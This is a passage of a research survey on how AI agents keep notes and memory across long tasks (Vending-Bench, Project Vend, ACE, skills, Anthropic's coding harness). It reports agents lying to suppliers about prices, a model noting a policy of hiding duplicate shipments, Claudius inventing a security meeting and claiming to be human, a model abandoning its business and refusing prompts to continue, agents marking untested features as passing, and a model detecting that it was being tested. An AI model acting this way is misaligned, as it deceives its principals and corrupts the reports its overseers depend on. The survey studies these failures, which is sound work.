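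Other models finished sooner, with different help. GPT-5.1 completed Pokémon Crystal, a longer game, in 9,454 steps and 108 hours, using a harness that was fairly minimal but included a map. In early 2026, a Gemini model also finished Pokémon Blue without the map and ready-made helpers used in 2025, though it could write programs to plan its routes.

A race between two Gemini models comes closest to a fair comparison. Zhang had both play Pokémon Crystal at the same time, as he describes in *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*. Gemini 3 Pro needed 24,178 turns, 43% fewer than the 42,108 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Aigazine's *Gemini 3 Pro beats Pokémon Crystal in 24,178 turns*. With one run per model, luck may account for some of the gap. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”* reports that Gemini 3 Pro still sometimes acted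 on unchecked guesses, such as that a radio in the game worked like a menu.

All these models were trained on text about the games, which can help them even when their notes fail. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026) therefore also tests agents on fan-made games with unfamiliar regions and rules. In Pokémon Red, its agent got its first creature but forgot this and kept trying to choose another. In the fan-made Pokémon Brown, it made no meaningful progress. Similarly, it quickly got its first creature in Pokémon Crystal but never got one in the fan-made Pokémon Prism.

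## Vending-Bench and Project Vend: running a business from notes

A business keeps running up costs while an agent pursues a wrong idea, whereas a Pokémon game stands still. The owner of a business also has to remember what is on order, when it is due and what to do when it arrives. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) tested whether agents can keep track of such obligations for months by having them run a simulated vending machine. The two founded Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests agents in simulated and real businesses.

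### The simulated business

The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It finds wholesalers with a search engine, asks them by email what they sell, and orders by sending product names, quantities, a delivery address and an account number. GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies, using real information about the companies. The goods reach the agent's storage a few days later, and the agent gets an email when they arrive. A second agent, standing in for a human helper, follows the main agent's instructions to move goods from storage to the machine, set prices and collect the cash. A program calculates each day's sales from the prices, the range of products, the day of the week, the season and the weather.

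Each action moves the simulated clock forward by between five minutes and five hours, and the agent can also skip to the next morning. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. Most runs use about 25 million tokens and take five to ten hours of real time.

At each step, the agent receives only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history. For older information, it has three kinds of external memory, none with a size limit. A scratchpad holds free-form notes. A key-value store returns the exact entry filed under a name, such as a supplier's account details. A vector database finds entries by meaning, as in BabyAGI. The agent must call a tool to read any of them.

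The final score is the agent's net worth, which consists of its cash, the money still in the machine and the wholesale value of its unsold goods.

### Scores and variation

Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. For comparison, one person with no experience of the task played for five hours through a chat window using the same tools.

| Player | Average net worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
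| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| Human, one run | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned far more than the human on average, but in five runs with the same tools, it increased its net worth in only three and sold nothing in the worst one. In its best run, it tracked the remaining units and average daily sales of each product and worked out that sales rose at weekends. There was only one human run, so we can't tell how much people's results vary, though the player thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt however many times they tried.

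### How a late delivery became a disaster

Most breakdowns began when the agent assumed that goods had arrived because it was the delivery date given in the supplier's confirmation. Deliveries could come later in the day, so the goods might not be there yet when the agent told its helper to restock the machine in the morning. The helper would then report that the items weren't in storage. The agent only had to wait for the delivery email or check again later, but it usually decided that something was seriously wrong.

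In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet also wrongly believed that ten days without sales would end the business. It searched for a support team that didn't exist, then declared the business closed. When the daily fee kept leaving its account, it concluded that someone was stealing from it and wrote to the FBI. It refused every prompt to continue, although it still had $476.

Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, before the goods arrived, and decided the supplier had cheated it. It threatened legal action every day, at first giving 30 days' notice and eventually one second. Each email added to a history in which the fraud looked like an established fact, as happened with the search for tea in Pokémon Blue.

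Models rarely recovered, but Gemini 2.0 Flash did in one run. It gave up on its business early. More than 800 messages later, it noticed that the delivery email was dated after its failed attempt to restock. It told the helper to try again and made some sales.

### One order, from purchase to shelf

An invented example shows what an agent has to record about an order and how much each lapse costs. The agent buys cola at $1 a can and sells six cans a day at $2, so it loses $6 in profit each day it has no cola. On the morning of day 10, the machine holds 30 cans, enough to last through day 14. The agent orders 60 more, and the supplier says they will arrive on day 14.

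The agent should first write down the order, with its quantity, price and due date. Suppose it doesn't, and the confirmation email drops out of its history. On the morning of day 13, it sees 12 cans left and no sign of an order, so it buys another 60. The duplicate order ties up $60 in ten days' worth of extra cola. Unsold cans still count towards net worth, but an agent that is short of cash may be unable to buy anything else.

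A reminder also works better if it ties restocking to the delivery email, as in "cola due on day 14, restock after the delivery email". With "cola arrives on day 14, restock", the agent sends the helper to an empty storeroom that morning. If the agent then spends five days complaining about the failed restocking, it loses $30 in sales over days 15 to 19.

The delivery email arrives on the afternoon of day 14, but the agent doesn't read it until the next morning, when the machine has run out. The agent should then change the order's status to "in storage" and rank restocking above tasks that can wait, such as comparing new suppliers. Ranking by slack, as in the street party example, would put restocking first. Each day the agent delays restocking costs $6.

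After restocking, the agent has to update its notes again. If they still list 60 cans in storage, it will count on a reserve it has already used. The machine runs out at the end of day 24, the helper finds nothing in storage, and cola ordered on day 25 doesn't go on sale until day 30, which costs another $30. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the opposite mistake in its run with the highest net worth. When the machine ran low, it ordered new goods instead of using the ones in storage, so its stock kept growing.

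A business with $500 could survive any of these losses. The agents in *Vending-Bench* did far more damage by abandoning their normal work over a problem that would have gone away on its own by the afternoon.

### Whether a full history causes the breakdowns

In their abstract, Backlund and Petersson suggest that the breakdowns do not stem from memory limits. For each model, they compared the day its history reached the 30,000-token limit with the day it stopped selling, both averaged over the model's runs.

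| Model | History full (day) | Sales stop (day) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51 | 102 |
| o3-mini | 52 | 86 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47 | 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 111 | 25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9 | 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 32 | 8 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.167, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Backlund and Petersson also argue that if long inputs caused the decline in performance, it should have happened while the history was still growing. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its history was full.

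The correlation is low because of one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, and rises to 0.81 without it. Even that doesn't prove that full histories cause breakdowns, because both columns depend on an agent's pace. An agent that uses fewer messages a day fills its history later and gets through more days before its 2,000 messages run out, so its sales can last longer. Comparing individual runs would be more informative than comparing nine averages.

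The argument about timing is evidence against the idea that the models failed only because their input kept getting longer. It is much weaker evidence against forgetting, because the harness starts dropping old messages just when the history is full. Seven of the nine models stopped selling after that point, three of them within a week. In the body of the paper, Backlund and Petersson draw a narrower conclusion than in the abstract, that growing input length can't be the *sole* cause.

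But forgetting probably doesn't explain the mistake about deliveries. Goods arrived within a few days, while most models took more than a month to fill their history, so the confirmation email would normally still have been in the model's input. The model misjudged what the email meant. When its history is full, an agent is more likely to lose something older, such as the address of a supplier it used two months ago.

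Backlund and Petersson also gave GPT-4o mini histories of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and it did worse with the larger ones. Context rot could explain this, as could imitation, since a longer history keeps an agent's earlier mistakes in its input for longer. Chance may also have contributed, because there were five runs per size and results varied widely between runs.

The models made little use of their external memory. GPT-4o mini didn't use its memory tools significantly more when its history was shorter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary in its scratchpad every day, covering sales, stock and how the day had gone, but never reread these summaries. Writing them may still have helped it think through the day's figures. The human player used the scratchpad for suppliers' email addresses and account numbers, which are easy to forget and needed for every order.

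The experiments therefore don't show how much good notes would help. Researchers could measure this by running the same model with and without the three stores, or by having the harness put a list of open orders into the context window each morning, but Backlund and Petersson report neither test.

### Project Vend: the first phase

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the products, set prices and dealt with customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves and posed as the wholesaler. Because the shop's full history would not fit in the context window, Claudius kept notes, such as balances and expected cash flow.

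The shop lost money. Customers talked Claudius into discount codes and free goods, including a cube of tungsten, a heavy metal. Its largest loss came from buying many of these cubes and selling them for less than it had paid. It also ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online.

One employee questioned the 25% discount for Anthropic staff, since they made up 99% of the customers. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

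Claudius may have forgotten its decision, or it may have remembered and given in to customers. Anthropic describes learning and memory as substantial challenges in this phase, but it also suspects that training the model to be helpful made it too willing to grant requests. A reminder of the new policy would help a forgetful agent, while an agent that can't refuse customers may need a checkout that rejects discount codes.

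Claudius also wrote a false note. On 1 April, it claimed to be a person who would make deliveries in a blue blazer. It then recorded in its notes a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place, in which it supposedly learned that it had been modified to believe it was a person as an April Fool's joke. After giving staff this explanation, it went back to normal. Anthropic does not know what caused the episode or how Claudius recovered.

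### Project Vend: the second phase

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers the second phase, in which Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It now had a customer relationship management system to track customers, suppliers, orders and deliveries. Its inventory always showed what it had paid for each item. It could also set itself reminders, browse the web and collect payment before placing an order. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, even as the business expanded to New York and London.

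Anthropic says required procedures were among the most effective changes. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic. Anthropic compares such procedures to institutional memory, which lets employees avoid a known mistake even if they never saw anyone make it.

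Showing each item's purchase cost beside it had a similar advantage. Claudius didn't have to realise that it needed to look the cost up, as an agent using MemGPT would.

The supervising agent was much less useful. Anthropic gave Claudius a chief executive called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and decided on financial requests. Discounts fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Cash approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, both of which gave up all the revenue from a sale. The two agents sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic concludes that Cash didn't help much and may have done harm, because it was the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. The critic in Gemini's Pokémon harness had the same limitation.

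A third agent, which designed and ordered custom clothing, did better. Anthropic thinks the clear separation of roles helped, because Claudius could concentrate on food and drink.

These judgements come from observing a shop while Anthropic was changing the model, the instructions and the tools, and while customers were growing tired of pressing for discounts. Claudius also remained gullible. During a vote to name the chief executive, it accepted an employee's unsupported claim about how colleagues had voted, and it eventually announced that a member of staff had become the real chief executive.

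### Vending-Bench 2 and the scores of 2026

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lengthens the simulation to a full year and adds difficulties. Suppliers may try to cheat the agent or go out of business, deliveries can be late, and customers may demand refunds at any time. The agent is scored only on its bank balance at the end of the year, so a duplicate order that it can't sell by then is a complete loss. Andon Labs also added better tools for notes and reminders. According to the online summary *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the model's context holds at most the latest 69,000 tokens.

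The table combines Andon Labs' published averages from September 2026 with two newer scores from November.

| Model | Reported in | Balance after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | $16,484 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | September | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | September | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 | September | $10,537 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | $9,628 |
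| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | $9,235 |

The November scores, for Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2, come from 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item about a post by Andon Labs. Gemini leads GPT-6 Astra by less than the $1,074 margin that Andon Labs gives for Astra's score, so the order of the top two is uncertain. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, nearly four times Gemini's score.

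In the original Vending-Bench, all models used their tools much less after about 120 days. The leading models in *Vending-Bench 2* use theirs at a steady rate for the whole year, and they are also good at finding low prices. It is unclear how much of this progress comes from notes, because the models and their tools improved together. It is also hard to tell from a final balance why an agent succeeded. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark, addresses this by measuring performance at individual sites and how it changes over time.

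Strong models still make memory errors. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that models "misremember prices all the time". Andon Labs therefore counts a false price as a lie only if the true price was in the context window or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. Claude Opus 5.5 lied by this standard when it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged roughly those amounts.

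Accurate, well-kept notes can also help an agent misbehave more consistently. Grok 4.7 sometimes received the same shipment twice, and it wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide this. Such a note works like a standing rule that no user gave, and the agent can keep following it long after the original decision has left its context window.

Andon Labs found that weak memory was one of Claude Fable 5.2's faults, according to 新智元. The model also placed only small orders, which didn't qualify for wholesale prices, and paid 40% more than necessary for the same goods. It recognised the test, recalled details from the *Vending-Bench* paper, and suspected that failing suppliers and complaining customers were traps. Andon Labs attributes only part of the low score to the resulting caution.

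Andon Labs has moved on to larger real businesses. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the company gave an agent based on Claude $100,000, a credit card and a shop in San Francisco with two human employees. The lease costs $7,500 a month for three years, so the agent has obligations that last three times as long as the simulated year.

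## Agentic Context Engineering: writing down lessons the model was not trained on

Claudius, the agent that ran Anthropic's shop, did better once it had to follow set procedures. An agent can also write such guidance for itself. After each task, it adds what it has learned to a document, which the harness puts in the context window for the next task. Nobody has to retrain the model, and people can read and correct what the agent has learned. The document contains general advice, and the agent usually gets all of it, whereas Smallville's harness retrieved past events from a memory stream.

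### Dynamic Cheatsheet

Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, tested a simple version of this idea. The model answers question xᵢ with the help of the current document Mᵢ. A curator, which is the same model with different instructions, then rewrites the document:

yᵢ = Gen(xᵢ, Mᵢ)

Mᵢ₊₁ = Cur(Mᵢ, xᵢ, yᵢ)

The curator doesn't see the correct answers, so it has to judge whether an answer was right and contains anything worth keeping. In another version, the harness retrieves three similar earlier questions with the model's answers, and the curator updates the document before the model answers the new question.

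The method worked best on the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers into an expression that equals 24. GPT-4o solved 10% of 100 puzzles without help and 99% with the retrieval version. Early on, it wrote a Python program that tries every combination, then reused the program from its document. With similar instructions but an empty document, it solved only 19%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept doing the arithmetic by hand and improved only from 12% to 14%.

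Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on the 30 questions of a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 23.3% to 50.0% with this method. The model reached 36.7% with an empty document, so about half of the gain came from better instructions. The document's contents added four correct answers. GPT-4o mini gained little. It solved too few problems to begin with, so its document filled with flawed strategies.

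### How one rewrite erased the document

The curator in Dynamic Cheatsheet has to reproduce the whole document even to add one sentence. Suzgun and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes wrote a remark such as "Previous content … preserved" instead of copying the old text, so the remark replaced the content it referred to.

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger loss with Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps, such as those for email, payments and music.

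| State of the document | Length in tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No document | 0 | 63.7% |
| Step 60 | 18,282 | 66.7% |
| Next step | 122 | 57.1% |

A single rewrite removed more than 99% of the text. Accuracy fell by 9.6 points and ended 6.6 points below that of an agent with no document. Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse. It is unclear why the agent did worse with the short version than with no document, since 122 tokens take up almost no room. The remaining advice may have been vague enough to mislead the agent, but this is one case, and some of the gap could be chance.

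In this case, nearly everything disappeared at once, whereas repeated summaries of an agent's working history can lose details gradually, as a later section describes. A harness could limit the damage by keeping the previous version and rejecting any update that makes the document much shorter. Zhang and colleagues instead designed a system in which the model never rewrites the whole document.

### Generator, Reflector and Curator

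Agentic Context Engineering, or ACE, divides the work among three roles, and the same model plays all three in the main experiments. The document, called a playbook, consists of entries, each with an identifier, a short piece of advice or information, and counters for how often the model has marked it as helpful or harmful.

The instructions for two of the roles include an example in which a user wants to know how much money he has sent to his roommates this year. It shows how a lesson gets into the playbook:

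1. The Generator attempts the task with the playbook in its context window. Its code searches payment descriptions for words like "rent" and arrives at a total of 79, when the correct total is 1,068.
2. The Reflector examines the attempt and any feedback, such as error messages or test results. It concludes that the agent should have looked up the roommates in the phone's contacts. It can refine its analysis over several rounds, and it marks the playbook entries as helpful, harmful or neutral.
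3. The Curator compares this lesson with the playbook and writes only what is missing, in this case a rule to identify people through the contacts.
4. An ordinary program adds the new entry and leaves the text of the others alone.

The program also removes duplicates by comparing the entries' embeddings, either after each update or only when the playbook outgrows the context window. This step can still lose information. For example, it might treat two entries as duplicates when they differ only in that one is about an app that numbers its pages from 0 and the other is about an app that starts from 1.

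To add a 100-token lesson to an 18,000-token document, a curator that rewrites everything has to produce 18,100 tokens without dropping anything. ACE's Curator writes only the new lesson, about 100 tokens. Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods on AppWorld's standard test tasks. The plain agent scored 53.3, ACE with full rewrites 56.9, and ACE with small additions 70.3. Switching from full rewrites to small additions accounts for 13.4 of ACE's 17-point gain.

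### Benchmark results and costs

ACE can learn offline, by going through a set of training tasks up to five times, or online, by attempting each test task and then learning from it. The table gives average scores on AppWorld's standard and harder tasks, with DeepSeek-V3.1 as the model. GEPA repeatedly rewrites an agent's instructions and selects the versions that work best.

| Method | Learned with correct solutions? | Score |
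|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | no learning | 42.4 |
| Training examples in the prompt | yes | 46.0 |
| GEPA | yes | 46.4 |
| ACE, offline | yes | 59.4 |
| ACE, offline | no | 57.2 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, online | no | 51.9 |
| ACE, online | no | 59.5 |

The online version of ACE began with a playbook from offline training. Without one, it scored 56.1, which reduces its lead over Dynamic Cheatsheet from 7.6 points to 4.2. The agent also didn't discover every lesson by itself, because the researchers put the roommates example, a lesson about AppWorld, in the instructions for the Reflector and Curator.

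ACE also helped with other models and other tasks. DeepSeek-V3.1's accuracy on a medical diagnosis test rose from 75.2% to 90.2% with ACE, and to 76.4% with GEPA. Llama 3.3 70B, a weaker model, gained only 2.4 points at labelling financial terms.

A long playbook makes every step more expensive. On AppWorld, the agent read about 366,000 tokens per task with ACE and 172,000 without it. In a test with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's servers could reuse earlier computation for 91.8% of ACE's input, which lowered its total input cost by 82.6%. An agent without ACE gets the same discount on its repeated text, so the playbook still raises the cost.

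Learning took 39 million input tokens with ACE and 204 million with GEPA. This comparison overstates ACE's advantage, because ACE went through the training tasks only once, with a single round of reflection.

Later researchers have questioned whether one fixed procedure suits every task. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) lets an agent revise both the document and its method for writing it. The resulting documents ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens, depending on the task. The paper reports higher accuracy than ACE on the training tasks with about a fifth as many attempts.

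### Instruction files for code repositories

Many software projects already give agents a document of this kind, a text file called AGENTS.md. It is kept in the project's repository, the folder that holds its code, and the harness loads it when the agent starts work. It typically describes how the code is organised, which tools to use and how to run the tests. More than 60,000 public repositories have one. Developers can write the file themselves or have a coding agent read the repository and write it.

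*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these files help. Its 138 tasks came from 12 lesser-known Python repositories whose developers had added instruction files. Each task was to fix a bug or add a feature, and the agent succeeded if its code passed all the tests. Four coding agents attempted every task once without a file, once with a model-written file, and once with the developers' file.

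| Model | No file | Model-written file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |

On average, the developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 points, and the model-written files lowered it by about 2 points. The difference between the two kinds of file was statistically significant, though neither change was significant on its own. Model-written files also made no significant difference on 300 tasks from popular repositories.

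Model-written files raised the cost of a task by 20% to 23% on average. The developers' files raised the average cost from $0.38 to $0.54 for GPT-5.2 and from $1.15 to $1.30 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The agents followed the files, which explains much of the extra cost. They ran more tests and read more of the code. They used uv, a program for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task on average when a file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. But descriptions of the repository didn't help them find the relevant code sooner.

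Most of the model-written text seems to have repeated what the agents could already read elsewhere. When the researchers deleted all other documentation, model-written files raised success by 2.7% on average and outperformed the developers' files. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore recommend including only instructions that an agent needs and can't find in the repository. Their tests don't measure whether the agents' code follows a project's conventions, although that is one of the main reasons to write such a file.

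Other evidence is limited and mixed. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) compared loading the whole file at the start with supplying only relevant pages. It cites another study, which found that the files saved time and tokens. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running coding agents, lists *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* and the study by Gloaguen and colleagues as null or conflicting results.

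### Reusable skills

A skill is a folder of instructions for a type of task, sometimes with scripts, templates or examples. The agent loads it only when needed, so a skill takes up less of the context window than a document that is always present. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined a sample of about 767,000 skills and found that the median main instruction file was about 1,200 tokens long.

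They then tested skills on 87 tasks from eight fields, including science, finance and cybersecurity. People had written the skills independently of the tasks, and the researchers rejected any that gave away a solution. They ran 18 combinations of model and harness on each task, three times with skills and three times without. With skills, the average success rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points.

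Skills helped most where the model's training had probably covered the procedures least. They added 28.8 points in natural science, compared with 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics. On one task about reusing stored computation in language models, success rose from 1.9% to 94.4%.

For three of the combinations, Li and colleagues also had the agent write its own skills before it attempted each task. The table shows the change in success rate compared with having no skills.

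| Agent | With curated skills | With skills it wrote itself |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | +18.2 points | −8.1 points |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | +19.7 points | −11.3 points |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | +24.8 points | −11.5 points |

Some of the self-written skills contained wrong advice, stated with confidence. In other cases, the agent never found the skills it had written, or wrote them instead of working on the task. The drop in performance therefore reflects more than the quality of the advice.

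Agents would probably gain less from curated skills in everyday use than the average gain measured here, because the researchers excluded tasks on which skills made no measurable difference and each remaining task came with suitable skills. *SkillBuffBench* (2026), a newer benchmark, aims to test agents that must choose skills from a whole library and may also have memories of earlier work, but so far it describes only the design. Scores from different papers are also hard to compare, because researchers have used versions of *SkillsBench* with 85, 86 and 87 tasks, and some tasks changed between versions, as *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) points out.

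These results don't contradict ACE's, because the models wrote from different information. A model that writes an AGENTS.md file summarises code that the agent can read anyway. The agents in *SkillsBench* wrote their skills before trying the task, so they could only draw on what they already knew. ACE's lessons come from attempts at the task, and in the best case the model learns exactly where an attempt went wrong.

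Zhang and colleagues argue that models benefit from long, detailed playbooks, but Li and colleagues found gains of 19 to 21.5 points with compact and standard-length skills and only 0.7 points with comprehensive documentation. Tasks with four or more skills also improved less than tasks with one to three, although they may have been harder to help with. A playbook's length may matter less than whether its details are new to the model.

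### Overgeneralised lessons

One success doesn't show an agent how widely a method applies. GPT-4o's program for the Game of 24 is a good example. For n numbers, there are n! possible orders, 4ⁿ⁻¹ ways to choose the operations, and Cₙ₋₁ ways to place the brackets, where C is a Catalan number. A program that tries every expression has to check

n! · Cₙ₋₁ · 4ⁿ⁻¹

possibilities. For four numbers, that is 24 · 5 · 64 = 7,680, which takes a moment. Now suppose the agent records the lesson as "solve number puzzles by trying every combination" and later gets a puzzle with ten numbers. It would have about 4.6 quadrillion expressions to check, which would take almost 150 years at a million per second. The lesson should have included the size of the puzzles on which the method worked.

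A correction after a failure can also be too broad. In another example from ACE's instructions, an agent has to count a user's playlists, which the music app returns in pages. Its code stops after ten pages and finds 10 of 23 playlists. The recommended lesson is to always request pages until one comes back empty. This works in the example, but in an app that keeps returning its last page, the agent would never stop. A safer entry would name the app and describe how its list ends.

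Skills written by people can have the same fault. In *SkillsBench*, skills lowered agents' success on 13 of the 87 tasks, by up to 7.4 points. Some prescribed a needlessly elaborate procedure or replaced a better method the agent would have used by default. Others told the agent to use a solver (a program for finding solutions) that it couldn't debug. Li and colleagues trace these failures to skills that present one correct procedure without specifying when it applies. They propose that each skill state its limits and expected cost, and offer a simpler alternative.

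### The feedback that reliable lessons need

An agent first needs to know whether its attempt succeeded, and it often can't judge that reliably by itself. The code that missed 13 playlists ran without an error, so only a test against the correct number revealed the mistake. Without that test, the Reflector could have recorded the faulty loop as a success.

ACE's results on two financial tasks show how much depends on such information. In FiNER, the model labels each financial term with one of 139 categories, and in Formula, it calculates financial figures.

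| Condition | FiNER | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| No playbook | 70.7% | 67.5% |
| ACE offline, with correct answers | 78.3% | 85.5% |
| ACE offline, without them | 71.1% | 83.0% |
| ACE online, with correct answers | 76.7% | 76.5% |
| ACE online, without them | 67.3% | 78.5% |

Without correct answers, ACE still helped with the calculations, but on FiNER it barely improved accuracy offline and reduced it online. A wrong label produces no error message, so the Reflector has little to learn from. On AppWorld, where faulty code often fails visibly, ACE scored only 2.2 points lower when it learned offline without the correct solutions.

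A playbook can apparently still improve accuracy when the Reflector occasionally gives bad advice, at least if the correct answers are available the rest of the time. In another experiment on FiNER, Zhang and colleagues told the Reflector to give deliberately harmful advice at regular intervals. Accuracy was 76.1% when it did so at every fifth step, compared with 70.7% without a playbook, but fell to 66.7% when it did so at every step.

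An agent can succeed at a task without a particular lesson having helped. If a playbook entry has nine helpful marks and one harmful mark, but the agent would have solved nine out of ten such tasks anyway, the entry only makes the playbook longer. ACE's counters can't show this because they record how the model rated entries it had already used. A better test is to run the same tasks with and without the entry and compare the success rates, as *SkillsBench* does for skills.

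Such comparisons need many runs. *SkillsBench* used 9,396 to compare two conditions. In Gloaguen and colleagues' study, the success rates had standard errors of about four points even with 138 tasks, so a test of that size could not reliably detect an entry that raises success by one point. Regularly testing the whole playbook on tasks the agent didn't learn from is more practical, with individual entries tested only when they affect many tasks or could do serious harm.

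## Anthropic's coding harness: handing work over through files

Playbooks and skills carry general advice from one task to the next. An agent building a large program also needs a record of that particular job, because the work doesn't fit in one context window and the agent has to find out in each new session what is already finished. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes a way to keep this record in files. It compares the problem to a software project in which engineers work in shifts and arrive with no memory of the previous shift.

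The test project was a copy of claude.ai, the website where people chat with Claude. At first, the harness only gave the model a short request to build the copy, ran it in a loop and compacted its history when necessary. Even Claude Opus 4.5 failed to build an app fit for real users. It tended to attempt everything at once and run out of context halfway through a feature. In the next session, the model found unfinished, undocumented code and spent much of its time guessing what had happened and getting the app to run again. Compaction didn't prevent this, because the summaries didn't always contain clear instructions.

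Other failures came later in the project. A new session would see that some features worked and declare the job finished. The agent also marked features as complete without testing them as a user would. It often ran small tests of the code or sent requests to the server, but did not notice that the feature failed in the browser.

### The initialiser and the coding agents

Anthropic's solution uses two kinds of agent, which have the same model, tools and system prompt and differ only in their first user message. The initialiser runs in the first session and writes a script that starts the app, a progress file in which agents log their work, and a list of features. It also makes the first commit in Git, a program that stores successive versions of code. Every later session runs a coding agent, which starts with an empty context window, reads these files and works on one feature.

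For the copy of claude.ai, the initialiser expanded the short request into more than 200 features. One is a "New Chat" button that creates a fresh conversation. Its entry lists five steps for checking this, such as clicking the button and verifying that the conversation appears in the sidebar, and ends with a "passes" field set to false. Because every feature starts out marked as failing, a coding agent that finds a half-built app can see how much is left to do.

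The list is an anchor like Manus's to-do file, but the coding agents have less freedom to change it. In the prompt, Anthropic tells them to edit only the "passes" field and says it is unacceptable to remove or edit tests. Anthropic tried keeping the list in Markdown, a simple format for text documents, but settled on JSON, a stricter format that stores data in named fields. It reports that the model was less likely to change or overwrite a JSON file inappropriately, but gives no figures.

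Prabaker and Wilson (2026), two Anthropic employees, acknowledge in their talk *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* that JSON doesn't make such edits impossible. A harness could enforce the rule with a short program that compares the list before and after each session and rejects any change outside the "passes" field.

### One session from start to end

Suppose the "New Chat" button is the next feature to build. The session runs as follows:

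1. The agent checks which folder it is in, since it may edit only the files there.
2. It reads the progress file, the feature list and the latest entries in Git's history.
3. It runs the setup script to start the app, opens a chat in the browser, sends a message and checks that a reply arrives. If something is broken, it repairs that first.
4. It chooses the most important failing feature, in this case the button, and writes the code.
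5. It carries out the listed steps in the browser, using a tool that lets it click, type and take screenshots.
6. If they all succeed, it sets "passes" to true, commits the code with a description of the change and adds a summary to the progress file.

The session should end with code that another developer could extend without cleaning it up first. If a change turns out badly, the agent can use Git to return to a version that worked.

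Only part of this handover depends on how well the model summarises. The progress notes and commit descriptions may leave things out, but the code and Git's record of every change are exact. The method suits programming well because the code itself records most of the work. Anthropic optimised the design for web apps, though it expects some of the lessons to apply to scientific research and financial modelling. It does not report success rates with and without each file, but other researchers have since measured the value of work saved in a repository, as the next section describes.

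A wrong entry in the feature list can do lasting harm, like the false notes in the Pokémon games. Coding agents choose their work from the features marked as failing, so if one agent wrongly marks a feature as passing, later agents have little reason to return to it. If this happened to, hypothetically, 5% of 200 features, the finished list would show ten broken features as passing. The check at the start of each session would catch only faults in the app's basic functions.

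Browser testing makes wrong entries less likely, and Anthropic says it dramatically improved performance. But Claude couldn't see the browser's built-in alert boxes, and features that relied on them tended to have more bugs.

### Context anxiety and resets

Anthropic had another reason to start each session with an empty context window. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tracked its token use more closely than earlier models did, and it began to wrap up its work as the limit approached. Anthropic calls this context anxiety. Unlike a model with context rot, one with context anxiety may still be working well when it stops.

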